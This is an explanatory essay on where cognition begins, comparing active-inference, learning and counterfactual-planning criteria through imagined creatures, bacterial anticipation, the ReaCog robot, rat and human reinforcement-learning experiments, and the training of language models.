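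No creature can calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to know everything outside it that affects its senses. Free energy is a substitute that depends only on the creature's sensory and internal states, and it is never smaller than the surprise. A creature can reduce free energy by changing its internal states to fit what it senses, or by acting so that what it senses fits what it expects. Someone dazzled by a lamp, for example, can switch it off or turn away. This combination of perception and action is called active inference.

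According to the theory, every organism that does this has a generative model, which assigns probabilities to the outside causes of its sensations. If every organism has such a model, having one can't distinguish cognitive organisms from the rest. Corcoran and colleagues therefore compare different kinds of generative model, using three imaginary creatures.

### Three imagined creatures

The simplest creature is loosely based on *E. coli*. It expects to find nutrient molecules on its receptors, and empty receptors produce an error signal. The creature keeps swimming if the error is smaller than in the previous sample and tumbles if it is larger. This usually takes it towards food and uses few resources. The creature can't tell one nutrient from another, but it would gain nothing by doing so if all of them are equally nourishing.

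The simplified *E. coli* compares only two samples, so a chance dip in the signal can make it tumble out of a rich stream of food. It also keeps no record of where it has been. Corcoran and colleagues describe it as "locked in a perpetual present", and stress that real *E. coli* is much more complicated.

The second creature has a clock. Suppose the water gets colder and thicker at night, so swimming takes more energy. At first the creature responds as if it were swimming in a bad direction, and tumbles more often. After enough nights, it associates one phase of its clock with high energy use whatever it does, and it shifts the chemical work that needs the most energy to the warmer hours. It can do this without sensing temperature or light, because it only has to detect a regular change that its own actions do not explain.

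The creature's model has two levels. The lower level follows the latest sensations, while the upper level follows slower trends and treats brief departures from them as noise. As a result, the creature slows down at its usual hour even on a warm evening, and becomes active on a freezing morning when it would do better to wait. Such mistakes do less harm over time than reacting to every fluctuation. But a sudden and lasting change, like a move from a European winter to an Australian summer, would leave it badly adjusted until it updated its expectations.

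Biologists call this kind of advance regulation allostasis, whereas homeostasis corrects a disturbance after it has started. Corcoran and colleagues use the clock only as an illustration and do not claim that organisms learn their daily rhythms this way.

The third creature can also predict where each of its possible actions would lead. Suppose that it can sense light, and that strong sunlight dries up patches of food. It simulates tumbling in a sunny world, where a random change of direction could be disastrous, and in a shady one, where it would be safer. It then judges which world is more like the real one. It might decide to stay in the shade while its food declines and risk a tumble only when the food is nearly gone.

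Simulating actions not taken would also let an agent reconsider a past decision that went badly, or prepare a second plan in case the first fails. It could also act just to find out which kind of world it is in. Simulation takes time and energy, but Corcoran and colleagues assume that the benefits outweigh these on average.

### Why only the third creature counts

The second creature learns, so it meets Ginsburg and Jablonka's criterion. Corcoran and colleagues still don't count it as cognitive, because its representations never completely detach from what it senses. It can prepare for the night, but it can't consider what would happen if it swam at night. The third creature can consider this and decide against swimming without having to get cold first.

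Corcoran and colleagues reject matching the three creatures to bacteria, to fish and reptiles, and to cleverer animals such as rats, crows and monkeys, though the match would seem natural. Real bacteria combine information from several senses and adjust to reliable patterns in their surroundings, so perhaps every living thing has at least some of the second creature's abilities. The third creature is also not necessarily better adapted than the others, since a simple organism can deal with everything that matters in its own surroundings.

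Corcoran and colleagues then consider whether cognition has a real boundary or gradually fades into simpler forms of regulation. They argue for a boundary by criticising people who credit bacteria and plants with "minimal" or "proto-" cognition. If proto-cognition lacks some ingredient of full cognition, these people should say what it is. If it is only a weaker version, they should say whether it becomes genuine at some point. Corcoran and colleagues propose that the missing ingredient is counterfactual processing.

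This is a fair complaint about vague terms, but it doesn't show where the boundary is. Someone who defines cognition as the ability to learn already has a boundary and does not need the word "proto-cognition". Lyon makes a similar complaint about the word "minimal" and concludes that bacteria are simply cognitive.

The better argument for this boundary is that only the third creature compares actions before taking any of them. Some animals may do this much less well than humans, but Corcoran and colleagues regard that as a difference of degree. They also leave open which organisms meet the criterion, and would accept that *E. coli* is cognitive if experiments showed that it seeks out information in order to plan its later swims. They concede that a gradual scale would be better if sophisticated cognition simply emerges as anticipatory regulation becomes more powerful.

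### Scoring an action before taking it

Free energy depends on what a creature senses now, so it can't score an action that the creature has not yet taken. For that, the theory uses expected free energy, which depends on what the creature would probably observe if it acted. The creature scores each policy, meaning an action or a sequence of actions, and prefers the one with the lowest score. The score is the sum of two terms:

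- **Risk** is the divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones, Σ q(o) ln [q(o)/p(o)]. Here q(o) is the predicted probability of outcome o, and p(o) is its probability under the creature's preferences.
- **Ambiguity** is the expected uncertainty of outcomes given their causes, Σ q(s) H(s). Here q(s) is the predicted probability of cause s, and H(s) = −Σ p(o|s) ln p(o|s) is the entropy of the outcomes when s is the cause.

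Preferences appear as probabilities because the theory makes no distinction between the conditions a creature prefers and those it expects to be in.

Suppose a creature's preferences are 0.9 for finding food and 0.1 for finding none. Under policy A, it returns to a familiar patch, which has food on 70 per cent of visits. Under policy B, it goes to a new patch, which is equally likely to be good (always has food) or bad (never has food).

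For A, the risk is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154. The ambiguity is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611, because even a creature that knows everything about this patch can't tell whether the next visit will bring food. For B, the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.511. The ambiguity is zero, because each kind of patch has only one possible outcome.

| Policy | Chance of food | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
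|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the familiar patch | 0.7 | 0.154 | 0.611 | 0.765 |
| B, the new patch | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

B scores better, although it yields food less often, because one visit reveals whether the new patch is good or bad. Another visit to the familiar patch would teach the creature nothing new. The same scores come from taking the expected surprise, measured against the creature's preferences, and subtracting the information gained, which gives 0.765 − 0 for A and 1.204 − 0.693 for B. The 0.693 is ln 2, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

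The result depends on how strongly the creature prefers food. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, A has the lower, and therefore better, score (1.389 against 1.614), so a creature that badly needs a meal returns to the familiar patch. The formula also favors B for the information it provides, even if the creature could never use that information because this was its last meal. A fuller calculation would score longer policies, in which what the creature learns on the first visit can affect where it goes next.

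Corcoran and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a cookie in someone's hand, which might have been a gift or taken from the jar. This example is less helpful because it concerns uncertainty about what caused a known outcome, whereas the formula measures how uncertain the outcome is when the cause is known.

Calculating expected free energy involves counterfactual inference because the creature visits only one patch but needs predictions for both in order to choose. Anything that actually makes the calculation must therefore represent the results of an action it does not take.

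### Whether anticipation is already enough

In *Is free-energy minimisation the mark of the cognitive?*, Kiverstein and Sims (2021) use the same theory to defend a much lower threshold. They propose that a system is cognitive if it regulates itself in anticipation, like a hiker who fills her water flasks before crossing a desert although she isn't thirsty. They object that an organism could learn, remember and make decisions without counting as cognitive under the stricter criterion, which they think requires too much intellect of simple organisms.

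They support their proposal with experiments on organisms that have no nervous system. When an animal swallows *E. coli*, the bacteria first get warmer and then run short of oxygen. In 2008, Tagkopoulos and colleagues warmed *E. coli* from 25 to 37 °C and found that the bacteria began to shut down their oxygen-based respiration before the oxygen fell. The experimenters then bred bacteria in conditions where warmth came before a rise in oxygen, and these bacteria lost this response. The response evolved because warmth was a reliable sign that oxygen would soon run out. Its loss shows that it is not an unavoidable chemical effect of heat.

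Yeast does something similar during brewing. The heat of fermentation activates genes that are useless or even harmful at the time but protect the cells from oxygen damage in the next stage.

The slime mould can anticipate a pattern it has met in its own lifetime. Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to cooler, drier air three times, an hour apart, and the moulds slowed down each time. They slowed again when the next dry spell was due, although the air stayed warm and damp. After this response had faded, a single dry spell brought it back.

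Purslane seedlings grow away from neighbours that might later shade them. They detect other plants by the colour of the light, because leaves absorb red light and reflect slightly longer wavelengths. Novoplansky and colleagues surrounded seedlings with a plastic rim two centimetres high, part green and part grey. The seedlings grew away from the green part, although it was so low that it affected their light only around sunrise and sunset.

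Kiverstein and Sims interpret all four cases as organisms accepting an immediate disadvantage to reduce their expected free energy. Corcoran and colleagues could reply that a response can reduce expected free energy without the organism calculating it. Nothing in the *E. coli* experiment suggests that a bacterium considers waiting to shut down respiration. Natural selection produced the early shutdown, because bacteria that shut down respiration early left more descendants than those that waited, and today's bacteria inherited the response.

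The slime mould is a better example, because it could not have inherited a response to a timetable that the experimenters chose. But it does only what the second creature does with its clock. Corcoran and colleagues allow that all living things may regulate themselves in anticipation, so none of these experiments contradicts them.

Kiverstein and Sims also cite a computer simulation by Tschantz and colleagues, in which agents modelled on bacteria had to learn about their surroundings while looking for food. An agent that starts with a poor model can get stuck, because the model leads it to make observations that don't improve the model. Agents that chose actions by expected free energy avoided this and learned the most useful models. These agents calculated the likely results of their actions before choosing, so they belong with the third creature. The simulation shows that such a creature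 could be very simple, which counters the view that planning needs a large brain, but it is not evidence that real bacteria plan.

Kiverstein and Sims's criterion also has trouble separating cognition from life. They do not want to equate the two, but they think that all organisms are capable of anticipatory regulation. Their criterion may separate cognitive from non-cognitive processes within an organism, but it does not separate cognitive organisms from non-cognitive ones. Even within an organism, it draws the line in an unexpected place. Kiverstein and Sims start from van Duijn and colleagues' idea that cognition began with the coordination of sensing and movement, but widen it to include chemical changes in the whole organism. Shutting down respiration is much more like the switch to digesting lactose, which van Duijn and colleagues consider mere metabolism, than it is like swimming.

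To test whether a bacterium does more than anticipate, an experiment would have to let it give up food now for information that helps only with a later choice, as in policy B. The bacterium would also have to seek the information when it was useful and not otherwise, because a fixed tendency to explore would lead it to give up the food either way.

### Whether the organism calculates anything

A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl minimises its height, and a soap film minimises its area, but neither calculates anything. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a system could likewise behave as if it minimised free energy without doing any such calculation. In 2020, Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg even described Watt's steam governor in terms of active inference.

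Supporters of the theory disagree about how literally to take it. Hohwy, one of Corcoran's co-authors, has argued elsewhere that even bacteria do something close to inferring the best explanation of their sensations. Van Es holds that the generative model is a tool scientists use to explain the organism, which need not itself contain probabilities or make inferences. Kiverstein and Sims reject Hohwy's view because it makes bacteria too much like scientists, but they still think an organism really is a model of its surroundings, in the sense that its internal organisation complements them.

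This middle position avoids crediting bacteria with beliefs, but it counts any organism that is well suited to its surroundings as a model of them, whatever goes on inside it. This brings back Thobani's worry about triviality. The position also weakens the claim that bacteria "select" actions by their expected free energy, because a good fit between an organism and its surroundings can explain why an inherited response works even if the organism selects nothing.

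The same doubt applies to the third creature. It could in principle behave just as Corcoran and colleagues describe by following a long list of inherited rules. That explanation becomes less plausible if the creature handles combinations of circumstances well that neither it nor its ancestors have met. Brain recordings can provide further evidence.

Corcoran and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Steiner and Redish in which rats ran around a track with four feeding sites. At each site, a tone signaled how long they would have to wait for food. When a rat passed up a short wait and then found a long one at the next site, it tended to look back, and cells in two areas of its brain fired in a pattern that matched the site it had left. The rat's brain therefore seems to represent the option it did not take. This doesn't prove that rats simulate future actions before choosing, but nobody has this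 kind of evidence for bacteria.

### A robot that tests its steps on a model

One can tell whether a machine simulates its actions by looking at its design. *ReaCog, a Minimal Cognitive Controller Based on Recruitment of Reactive Systems* (Schilling and Cruse, 2017) describes a small neural network that controls a six-legged walking robot. Like McFarland and Bösser before them, Schilling and Cruse take cognition to be the ability to plan ahead. They wanted to show that this ability doesn't require a large network.

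They started with a controller that is based on stick insects and does not plan. Each leg has three joints and its own controller, with one part that swings the leg forward and another that pushes it back against the ground. Each part suppresses the other, so only one is active at a time. When the foot touches the ground, the push begins, and when the leg has gone far enough back, the swing begins. A few rules coordinate neighbouring legs. For instance, a middle leg stays on the ground longer while the leg behind it is in the air. This is enough for the robot to walk over uneven ground without a map.

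ReaCog adds a way to deal with situations where the usual movements fail. Suppose the robot is about to lift a leg and would fall over if it did. The network selects a movement that it normally uses in other situations, such as a backward step. The choice is partly random, but depends on where in the body the problem is. The network first tests the movement on an internal model of the robot's body. If the simulation succeeds, the robot makes the movement. Otherwise, the network tries something else.

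*How and to what end may consciousness contribute to action?* also explains that the robot uses the same body model for ordinary walking. To plan, the network has to disconnect the model from the body so that the robot does not act out every movement it considers. Schilling, Rohlfing and Cruse (2012), in *Prediction as Internal Simulation*, argue that this flexible use of the model makes such a system cognitive, and that prediction alone is not enough. The second and third creatures differ in a similar way, since both predict but only the third can try out alternatives.

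In 2017, ReaCog controlled a simulated robot, and Schilling and Cruse planned to transfer it to a physical one. *Integrative Biomimetics of Autonomous Hexapedal Locomotion* presents HECTOR, a physical six-legged robot with 18 motorised joints, as a platform for research on topics including motion planning.

ReaCog meets the main requirement of the strict criterion because it evaluates a movement that it may never make and acts on the result. Its evaluation is very limited, since it checks whether a movement would work rather than scoring movements by their expected free energy. It also simulates its own body in its present predicament, whereas the third creature compares different ways the world might be. Corcoran and colleagues define cognition by what a system does with its representations, which gives them little reason to treat a robot differently from an animal, though they could still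 decline to call ReaCog cognitive because their definition is of biological cognition.

The robot also weakens the objection that the strict criterion demands too much intellect. It does not reason in words or reflect on its life, and the planning part adds only a small number of artificial neurons. But that part depends on a good body model and a stock of useful movements. Schilling and Cruse built the body model in, so the robot did not have to learn it.

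### Where the thresholds fall

The fourth of Ginsburg and Jablonka's five transitions produced animals that can imagine and plan. In *The Futures of the Past: The Evolution of Imaginative Animals*, Zacks, Ginsburg and Jablonka call this a major transition in the evolution of cognition. They look for signs of it in other vertebrates by studying episodic-like memory, which is memory for what happened, where and when.

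The strict criterion puts the start of cognition near this transition, but perhaps not exactly at it. Zacks and colleagues are interested in conscious imagination, whereas counterfactual inference need not be conscious and could be far simpler than what we normally call imagination. Some animals might therefore meet the strict criterion before reaching the fourth transition.

The table applies the three proposed thresholds to the imaginary creatures and two of the real cases, using only the behaviour described above.

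| Case | Regulates in anticipation | Learns | Compares actions before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creature that runs or tumbles on present error | No | No | No |
| *E. coli* that shuts down respiration when warmed | Yes | Not shown | No |
| Creature that adjusts to day and night | Yes | Yes | No |
| Slime mould that slows before a dry spell | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Creature that compares tumbling in sun and shade | Yes | Yes | Yes |

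Advocates of the learning criterion and of the strict one can agree on every entry in the table, which supports Gough's point that much of their dispute is about the word "cognitive".

Corcoran and colleagues see a real break between anticipation and simulation, while Kiverstein and Sims see a gradual increase in complexity. This disagreement is partly about mechanisms, so research on how animals plan could help to resolve it. ReaCog shows that the two views are closer than they seem. It plans with the same body model and movements that it uses for walking, so planning needs little new machinery. But the robot can't test a movement without making it until the network can disconnect the model from the body.

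## Learning without a model, and models without learning

ReaCog tests a movement on its body model before making it. An animal can also choose actions well without testing them, by remembering how much reward each action has brought before. This is called model-free choice in reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward. A model-based chooser instead works out an action's value from where the action leads and how good it is to be there now. The strong model criterion separates the two kinds of chooser, but the learning criterion doesn't, because both learn. Psychologists have spent almost a century devising experiments that show which kind of choice an animal is making.

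### Two ways to value an action

A model-free learner keeps one number for each action a, its value Q(a). After taking the action and receiving a reward r, it corrects the number by a fraction of the error:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The update is the same kind of correction as in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, applied to an action instead of a cue. The learner keeps no record of what the reward was.

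A model-based learner stores two things separately: the probability P(s|a) that action a leads to state s, and the value V(s) of being in that state. It combines them only when it has to choose:

Q(a) = Σ P(s|a) V(s).

Suppose an animal has learned that the left arm of a maze holds cheese, worth 10, and the right arm holds water, worth 6. Away from the maze, an experimenter makes the cheese worthless to the animal, perhaps by letting it fall ill after eating some. A model-based animal recalculates using the cheese's new value, gets 0 for left and 6 for right, and goes right on its next visit. A model-free animal still has the value 10 stored for left. If its learning rate is 0.2 and it always takes the arm with the higher value, it goes left three more times before it switches to the right.

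| Visits to the left arm since the change | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Left |
| 1 | 8 | 6 | Left |
| 2 | 6.4 | 6 | Left |
| 3 | 5.12 | 6 | Right |

With a learning rate of 0.5, a single visit would be enough for the switch. The speed of the switch is therefore a poor guide to how the animal chooses. The first choice after the change is a better guide, because only the model-based animal has a reason to go right before it has encountered the worthless cheese in the maze.

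"Model-free" is a technical term that doesn't necessarily rule out every kind of model. The stored 10 stays constant as long as the cheese keeps its value, and the animal uses it to choose. If the running total in a heating controller is a model of the draught, this number is a model of how rewarding the left arm is. The animal has no model of what the left arm contains, so it can't infer anything about the arm from new information about cheese. It clearly learns without a model in the strong sense. It lacks a model in the weak sense only if a model has to include what follows from what.

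### Latent learning and devaluation in rats

In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats through a maze with 14 junctions, once a day. One group always found food at the end and made fewer wrong turns as the days went by. Another group never found any and improved only a little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. On the twelfth day, after a single meal there, these rats made about as few wrong turns as the first group. They had evidently learned the layout before they found any food there, which psychologists call latent learning.

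A model-free learner would have little to learn from during those ten days, because every run ended without food. After the first meal it could strengthen the turns it had made on that run, including the wrong ones, and it would need more runs to tell the wrong turns from the right ones. But getting out of the maze may have been a small reward in itself. That would explain why even the rats that never ate there improved slightly, and it might explain some of the sudden jump.

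Outcome devaluation, the real experiment behind the cheese example, is harder to explain away. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, while another kind arrived regardless of what the rats did. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats got the lever back, those that had come to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed it less. Every rat had been ill and had come to dislike one kind of pellet, so general queasiness cannot account for the difference.

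The lever brought no food during the test, so a model-free rat could not taste the unpleasant pellets and correct its stored value. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) describe a common variant with two levers and two flavours. A model-based rat should avoid only the lever whose flavour has lost its value, while a model-free rat should treat the two levers alike. They also report that rats are sensitive to devaluation early in training, but after long training under suitable conditions they can keep pressing for food they no longer want. Many researchers interpret this as a shift from model-based to model-free control.

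The same rat can therefore pass the test in its first week and fail it later, with the same lever. If counterfactual inference is what makes a system cognitive, the criterion must be the rat's capacity for it, since nobody would say that practice had stopped the rat from being cognitive. The devaluation test is also fairly easy to pass. A rat can do so without imagining anything, as long as it has stored that this lever leads to that food and consults the food's present value.

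### The two-step task

A rat can undergo devaluation only a few times, so each rat provides very little data. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, devised a task that poses a similar problem on every trial. Seventeen adults each played 201 trials. They first chose between two options. One led to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen otherwise, and the other had the reverse probabilities. Each screen offered two more options, each of which might pay money. The chances of payment drifted slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the players had to keep learning.

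The informative trials are those on which something unusual happens. To simplify, give each screen a single value of 0.5, and call the option that usually leads to pink A and the other one B. A player chooses A, lands on blue against the odds, and wins. A model-free player with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the value of A from 0.5 to 0.75 and will probably choose A again. A model-based player raises the value of the blue screen to 0.75 and then calculates:

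Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

B is now the better choice because it usually leads to blue, so the model-based player tends to abandon the option that has just led to a win.

| Last trial | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Stay | Stay |
| Unusual screen, win | Stay | Switch |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
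| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Stay |

The players showed both patterns. Winning generally made them more likely to repeat a choice, but less so after an unusual screen. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that averages the two kinds of value, and the median player gave 61 per cent of the weight to the model-free value and 39 per cent to the model-based one. The effect of reward was reliable in 14 of the 17 players, the sign of planning was reliable in 10, and both were reliable in 7.

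Daw and colleagues also scanned the players' brains as they played. They looked at the ventral striatum, where activity follows the difference between the reward a person gets and the reward they expected. This signal reflected expectations from both the model-free system and planning, although researchers had thought that the expectations came from the model-free system alone. Planning was also reflected more strongly in the signal of players who relied on it more in their choices. This makes it harder to divide a brain into a part that meets the strong criterion and a part that merely learns.

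### Habits that look like plans

Planning barely helped these players. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a model-based learner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, where chance gives 50. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain in accuracy from planning on this task. People may plan anyway because the experimenter has explained the set-up, but an animal is likely to use an easier strategy. Akam and colleagues therefore examined a version with larger rewards for good choices. Each first option leads to its usual state on 80 per cent of trials, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the two swap every 50 trials. Here the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent.

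The change makes planning worthwhile, but it also makes the test less trustworthy. A purely model-free learner ignores whether it has reached the usual state, yet its choices now seem to take this into account. This happens because of the preferences it had before the trial. When it strongly prefers one option, it has usually picked the better one, so wins tend to come after usual transitions and losses after unusual ones. It also tends to stay with that option whatever happens. Sorting the trials by outcome therefore shows more staying after the same events that make a planner stay. Akam and colleagues confirm that a known statistical correction, which takes into account whether the choice was the better one, stops the model-free learner from looking like a planner.

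No such correction helps with a model-free learner that represents its situation in more detail. Suppose it treats "I have just won in state a" and "I have just lost in state a" as different situations, and likewise for state b, and learns separate values for its two options in each. It ends up with four fixed rules: after a win in a or a loss in b, choose A, and after a win in b or a loss in a, choose B. Once formed, these habits never need revising, but they produce the planner's pattern of staying and switching. They can be distinguished from planning only because nothing before the last trial affects the choice.

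A cleverer imitator tracks which state is currently good. If it starts undecided and wins in a, Bayes' rule raises its confidence in a from 0.5 to 0.8. Allowing for a 1 in 50 chance that the states have just swapped lowers this to 0.788, and another win in a raises it to about 0.94. The imitator then chooses A if a is probably good and B otherwise, following a fixed rule without predicting where A leads. But it wins about as often as the planner, and earlier trials influence its choices in much the same way. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by comparing how well each strategy fitted the choices, but they had 10 simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each, while a human player provides about 200 trials.

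They doubt that this undermines the human results, since the players knew the structure of the task and had little time to form such habits. Laboratory animals often get months of practice, so the worry is serious for them. One solution is to occasionally change which option leads to which state, as *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* does. A rule such as "after a win in a, choose A" then stops working, while a planner only has to update its transition probabilities. Studies of mental health still use versions of the two-step task to measure planning, as *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* shows.

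The imitator's confidence roughly tracks changes in a hidden fact about the world and guides what the imitator does. That confidence is an internal model in the weak sense, and a better one than a stored value. But the imitator works out nothing about actions it has not taken. A system that has a model but doesn't plan can therefore pass a test for planning.

### Stored predictions of future states

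Peter Dayan described an intermediate case in 1993, the successor representation. The learner stores, for each action, how often it can expect to be in each later state. Call this M(a, s). It values an action by combining these predictions with the present reward R(s) in each state:

Q(a) = Σ M(a, s) R(s).

In longer tasks, later visits count for less. The learner corrects M from experience much as a model-free learner corrects its values. In the cheese maze, the learner has stored that left ends at cheese and right ends at water. When cheese becomes worthless, the value of left falls from 10 to 0 at once, so this learner passes the devaluation test.

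An animal that relies on stored predictions of where each turn leads can adjust when a reward changes, but not when the route changes. Suppose that left leads through a black corridor to cheese, right leads through a white corridor to water, and the animal wants cheese. The experimenter swaps the cheese and the water, then puts the animal directly into each corridor to find what is now at the end. Back at the start, a model-based animal can combine "left leads to black" with "black leads to water" and turn right for the cheese. An animal with stored predictions still expects cheese on the left, because it hasn't run from the start since the swap. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested people on both kinds of problem and found that the participants adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes, which suggests that human choice relies partly on stored predictions.

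Such a learner seems to fall slightly short of the strong criterion. It compares where two actions would take it before taking either, but it looks the answers up, and it can't work out how an action would turn out if the world were different, as Corcoran and colleagues' third creature can. Akam and colleagues suggest thinking of model-free and model-based choice as the ends of a spectrum, and the successor representation is a good reason to do so. Calling a training method model-free also doesn't settle whether the resulting agent meets the criterion, since a network trained that way may come to plan internally.

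### Learning with a model and acting without one

A system can also use a model to learn a habit and then act on the habit alone. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain may do this, using a model's predictions to help train a model-free system that later selects the actions planning favored, without planning. Dyna, a machine learning method, similarly trains a model-free learner on experiences simulated by a model.

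Langer and Ay (2024), in *Outsourcing Control Requires Control Complexity*, found something similar in simulated robots on a racetrack. Each robot was a disc with two wheels and two sensors that detected only whether a wall was within range. It had to avoid the walls, because touching one usually left it stuck. Some robots had a built-in predictor that had to learn what the sensors would register next. The others had no built-in predictor, but their learning procedure could use an accurate record of what had followed what in their experience so far. All the robots trained for 20,000 steps. The success rate is the share of steps on which a robot was not stuck.

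| Robot | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 7.95% |
| Learns its own predictor, controller in two separate halves | 8.01% |
| Learns its own predictor, connected controller | 15.21% |
| Consults the accurate record, controller in two separate halves | 33.69% |
| Consults the accurate record, connected controller | 33.83% |

The robots with no built-in predictor had access to a better model than the others did, although it was outside them. They were not model-free in the technical sense, and they also learned. The comparison shows that a model is hard to acquire, not that robots do better without one. A robot that had to learn a model did hardly better than chance unless the two halves of its controller could share information.

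After training, the controllers of successful robots that consulted the record had almost no influence on their movements, and the robots reacted nearly directly to their sensors. In the successful robots with their own predictor, information exchange within the controller rose for the first 400 steps or so and then fell sharply. Langer and Ay's explanation is that a robot with an accurate model can find movements that are produced largely by its body and surroundings. Such a robot has learned by using a model but may hardly need it on its next lap. Whether it still meets the model criterion depends on whether past use counts.

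### Bacteria that prepare for what comes next

The opposite combination, a model without learning, occurs in *E. coli* that begin to shut down oxygen-based respiration when they get warm. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos and colleagues (2008) measured gene activity across the whole genome and found that warming changed it in much the same way as oxygen loss did, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation of oxygen loss with ultraviolet light was −0.06 and with osmotic stress 0.11, so the cells were not simply reacting to stress in general. After fewer than 100 generations in reversed conditions, the correlation between warming and oxygen loss had fallen to 0.06, measured 44 minutes after warming. The new strain also grew over 50 per cent faster in warm water rich in oxygen.

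Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found the same kind of anticipation with sugars. *E. coli* meets lactose before maltose as it passes through the gut. The Weizmann Institute's *It Pays to Plan Ahead* (2009) explains that lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose has no effect on the lactose genes. This one-way link matches the order of the sugars in the gut, and a general readiness for sugar would not explain it. Strains that met only lactose in the laboratory lost the response (after 500 generations, according to National Geographic's *Microcosm Week*). Selection can also create such a link. Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, alternated the sugar rhamnose with the toxic herbicide paraquat for about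 850 generations, and the bacteria evolved to prepare for paraquat when they met rhamnose.

Tagkopoulos and colleagues call their result "associative learning", and Mitchell and colleagues compare theirs to Pavlov's dogs. The resemblance is real, but when a bell no longer brings food, the same dog that used to salivate at it stops. In the bacteria, the response weakened because mutants with a weaker response left more descendants, so no cell had to change its own response. Yitzhak Pilpel, who led the sugar study, says that evolution here takes the place of conditioning. *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli* allows that epigenetic changes, which alter how a cell uses its genes but not the genes themselves, might also produce anticipation. If a cell's own experience caused such a change, that could be learning, but the results of the breeding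 experiments can be explained without it.

The population of bacteria could arguably count as a learner, since Davies counts a theatre company as one. Even so, each cell would still anticipate without having learned to.

The cell has a model in the weak sense. Its gene activity corresponds to a future oxygen level and stands in for the missing oxygen signal. This correspondence also helps explain the cell's success, as Thobani requires, because the response became a handicap once warmth no longer meant that oxygen would soon run out. But the model is very small, since it represents only the fact that oxygen runs out soon after warmth. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes a richer model in cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise by day and make the enzyme that captures nitrogen just before dark, because oxygen from photosynthesis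 would disable it. Their inherited clock corresponds to the whole cycle of day and night. Neither microbe shows any sign of comparing possible actions, so neither meets the strong criterion.

A real bacterium is an awkward example, since it may be able to learn something else. Tagkopoulos and colleagues also evolved simulated cells, whose networks changed only by random mutation and never because of what a cell had experienced. In one simulated world, food appeared shortly after either of two signals, but not when both came together. A learner that just adds up its cues can't solve this problem. The cells evolved a network that solved it with 31 links, of which only 11 were essential. Since they did this without learning, even success with compound cues is not evidence of learning unless the experimenter has seen the individual improve.

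Strong models don't have to be learned either. ReaCog's designers gave it its body model, and a satellite navigation device with a fixed map compares roads that the driver never takes. Like the tide-predicting machine, the device is not a counterexample to the model criterion, even though hardly anyone would call it cognitive.

In the table, a model has to include something about what follows what, so a stored value does not count.

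| | Has and uses a model | Has no model |
|---|---|---|
| Learns | A rat that presses less for a food that made it ill. Learning account: cognitive. Model account: meets the weak version, and the strong one if it compares outcomes before acting. | The model-free animal in the cheese maze. Learning account: cognitive. Model account: not cognitive on either version. |
| Does not learn | A simulated cell that evolved to predict food. Learning account: not cognitive. Model account: meets the weak version but not the strong one. | Watt's steam governor. Learning account: not cognitive. Model account: not cognitive on either version. |

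## Whether trained machines learn in the required sense

Whether a language model meets the learning criterion depends partly on which stage of its training and use one compares to an animal's life. A rat that falls ill after eating a food and later avoids it is the same animal throughout, so it is clear what did the learning. This is less clear for a language model, because developers train a network for weeks or months, fix its weights and then let people use many copies of it.

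### Training as a lifetime or as an ancestry

In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) takes training as a provisional model of how individual people learn. Rothschild argues that language models, image generators and game-playing programs are all trained by gradually correcting errors, and that they differ mainly in how hard it is to get the right answers needed for correction. For a language model these answers are easy to get, because any text already contains the next word.

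In the simplest case, the likeness to animal learning is exact. Take a network with one weight V for each cue, which predicts an outcome λ by adding up the weights of the cues present. Training usually reduces the squared error

E = ½(λ − ΣV)²

by moving each weight in proportion to −∂E/∂V. For every cue present, this comes to λ − ΣV. Multiplied by a learning rate αβ, it is the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had used the same rule to train a machine in 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner proposed it for animals.

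Rothschild admits that networks train on far more data than any person encounters, with algorithms that have no known counterpart in biology. His definition of learning, as any computational process that uses input to improve performance, is too broad to be a criterion of cognition. He accepts that it counts a word processor as learning when it changes the font at the user's request. But training would count as learning under a stricter definition too, because the examples cause large and lasting changes in the network.

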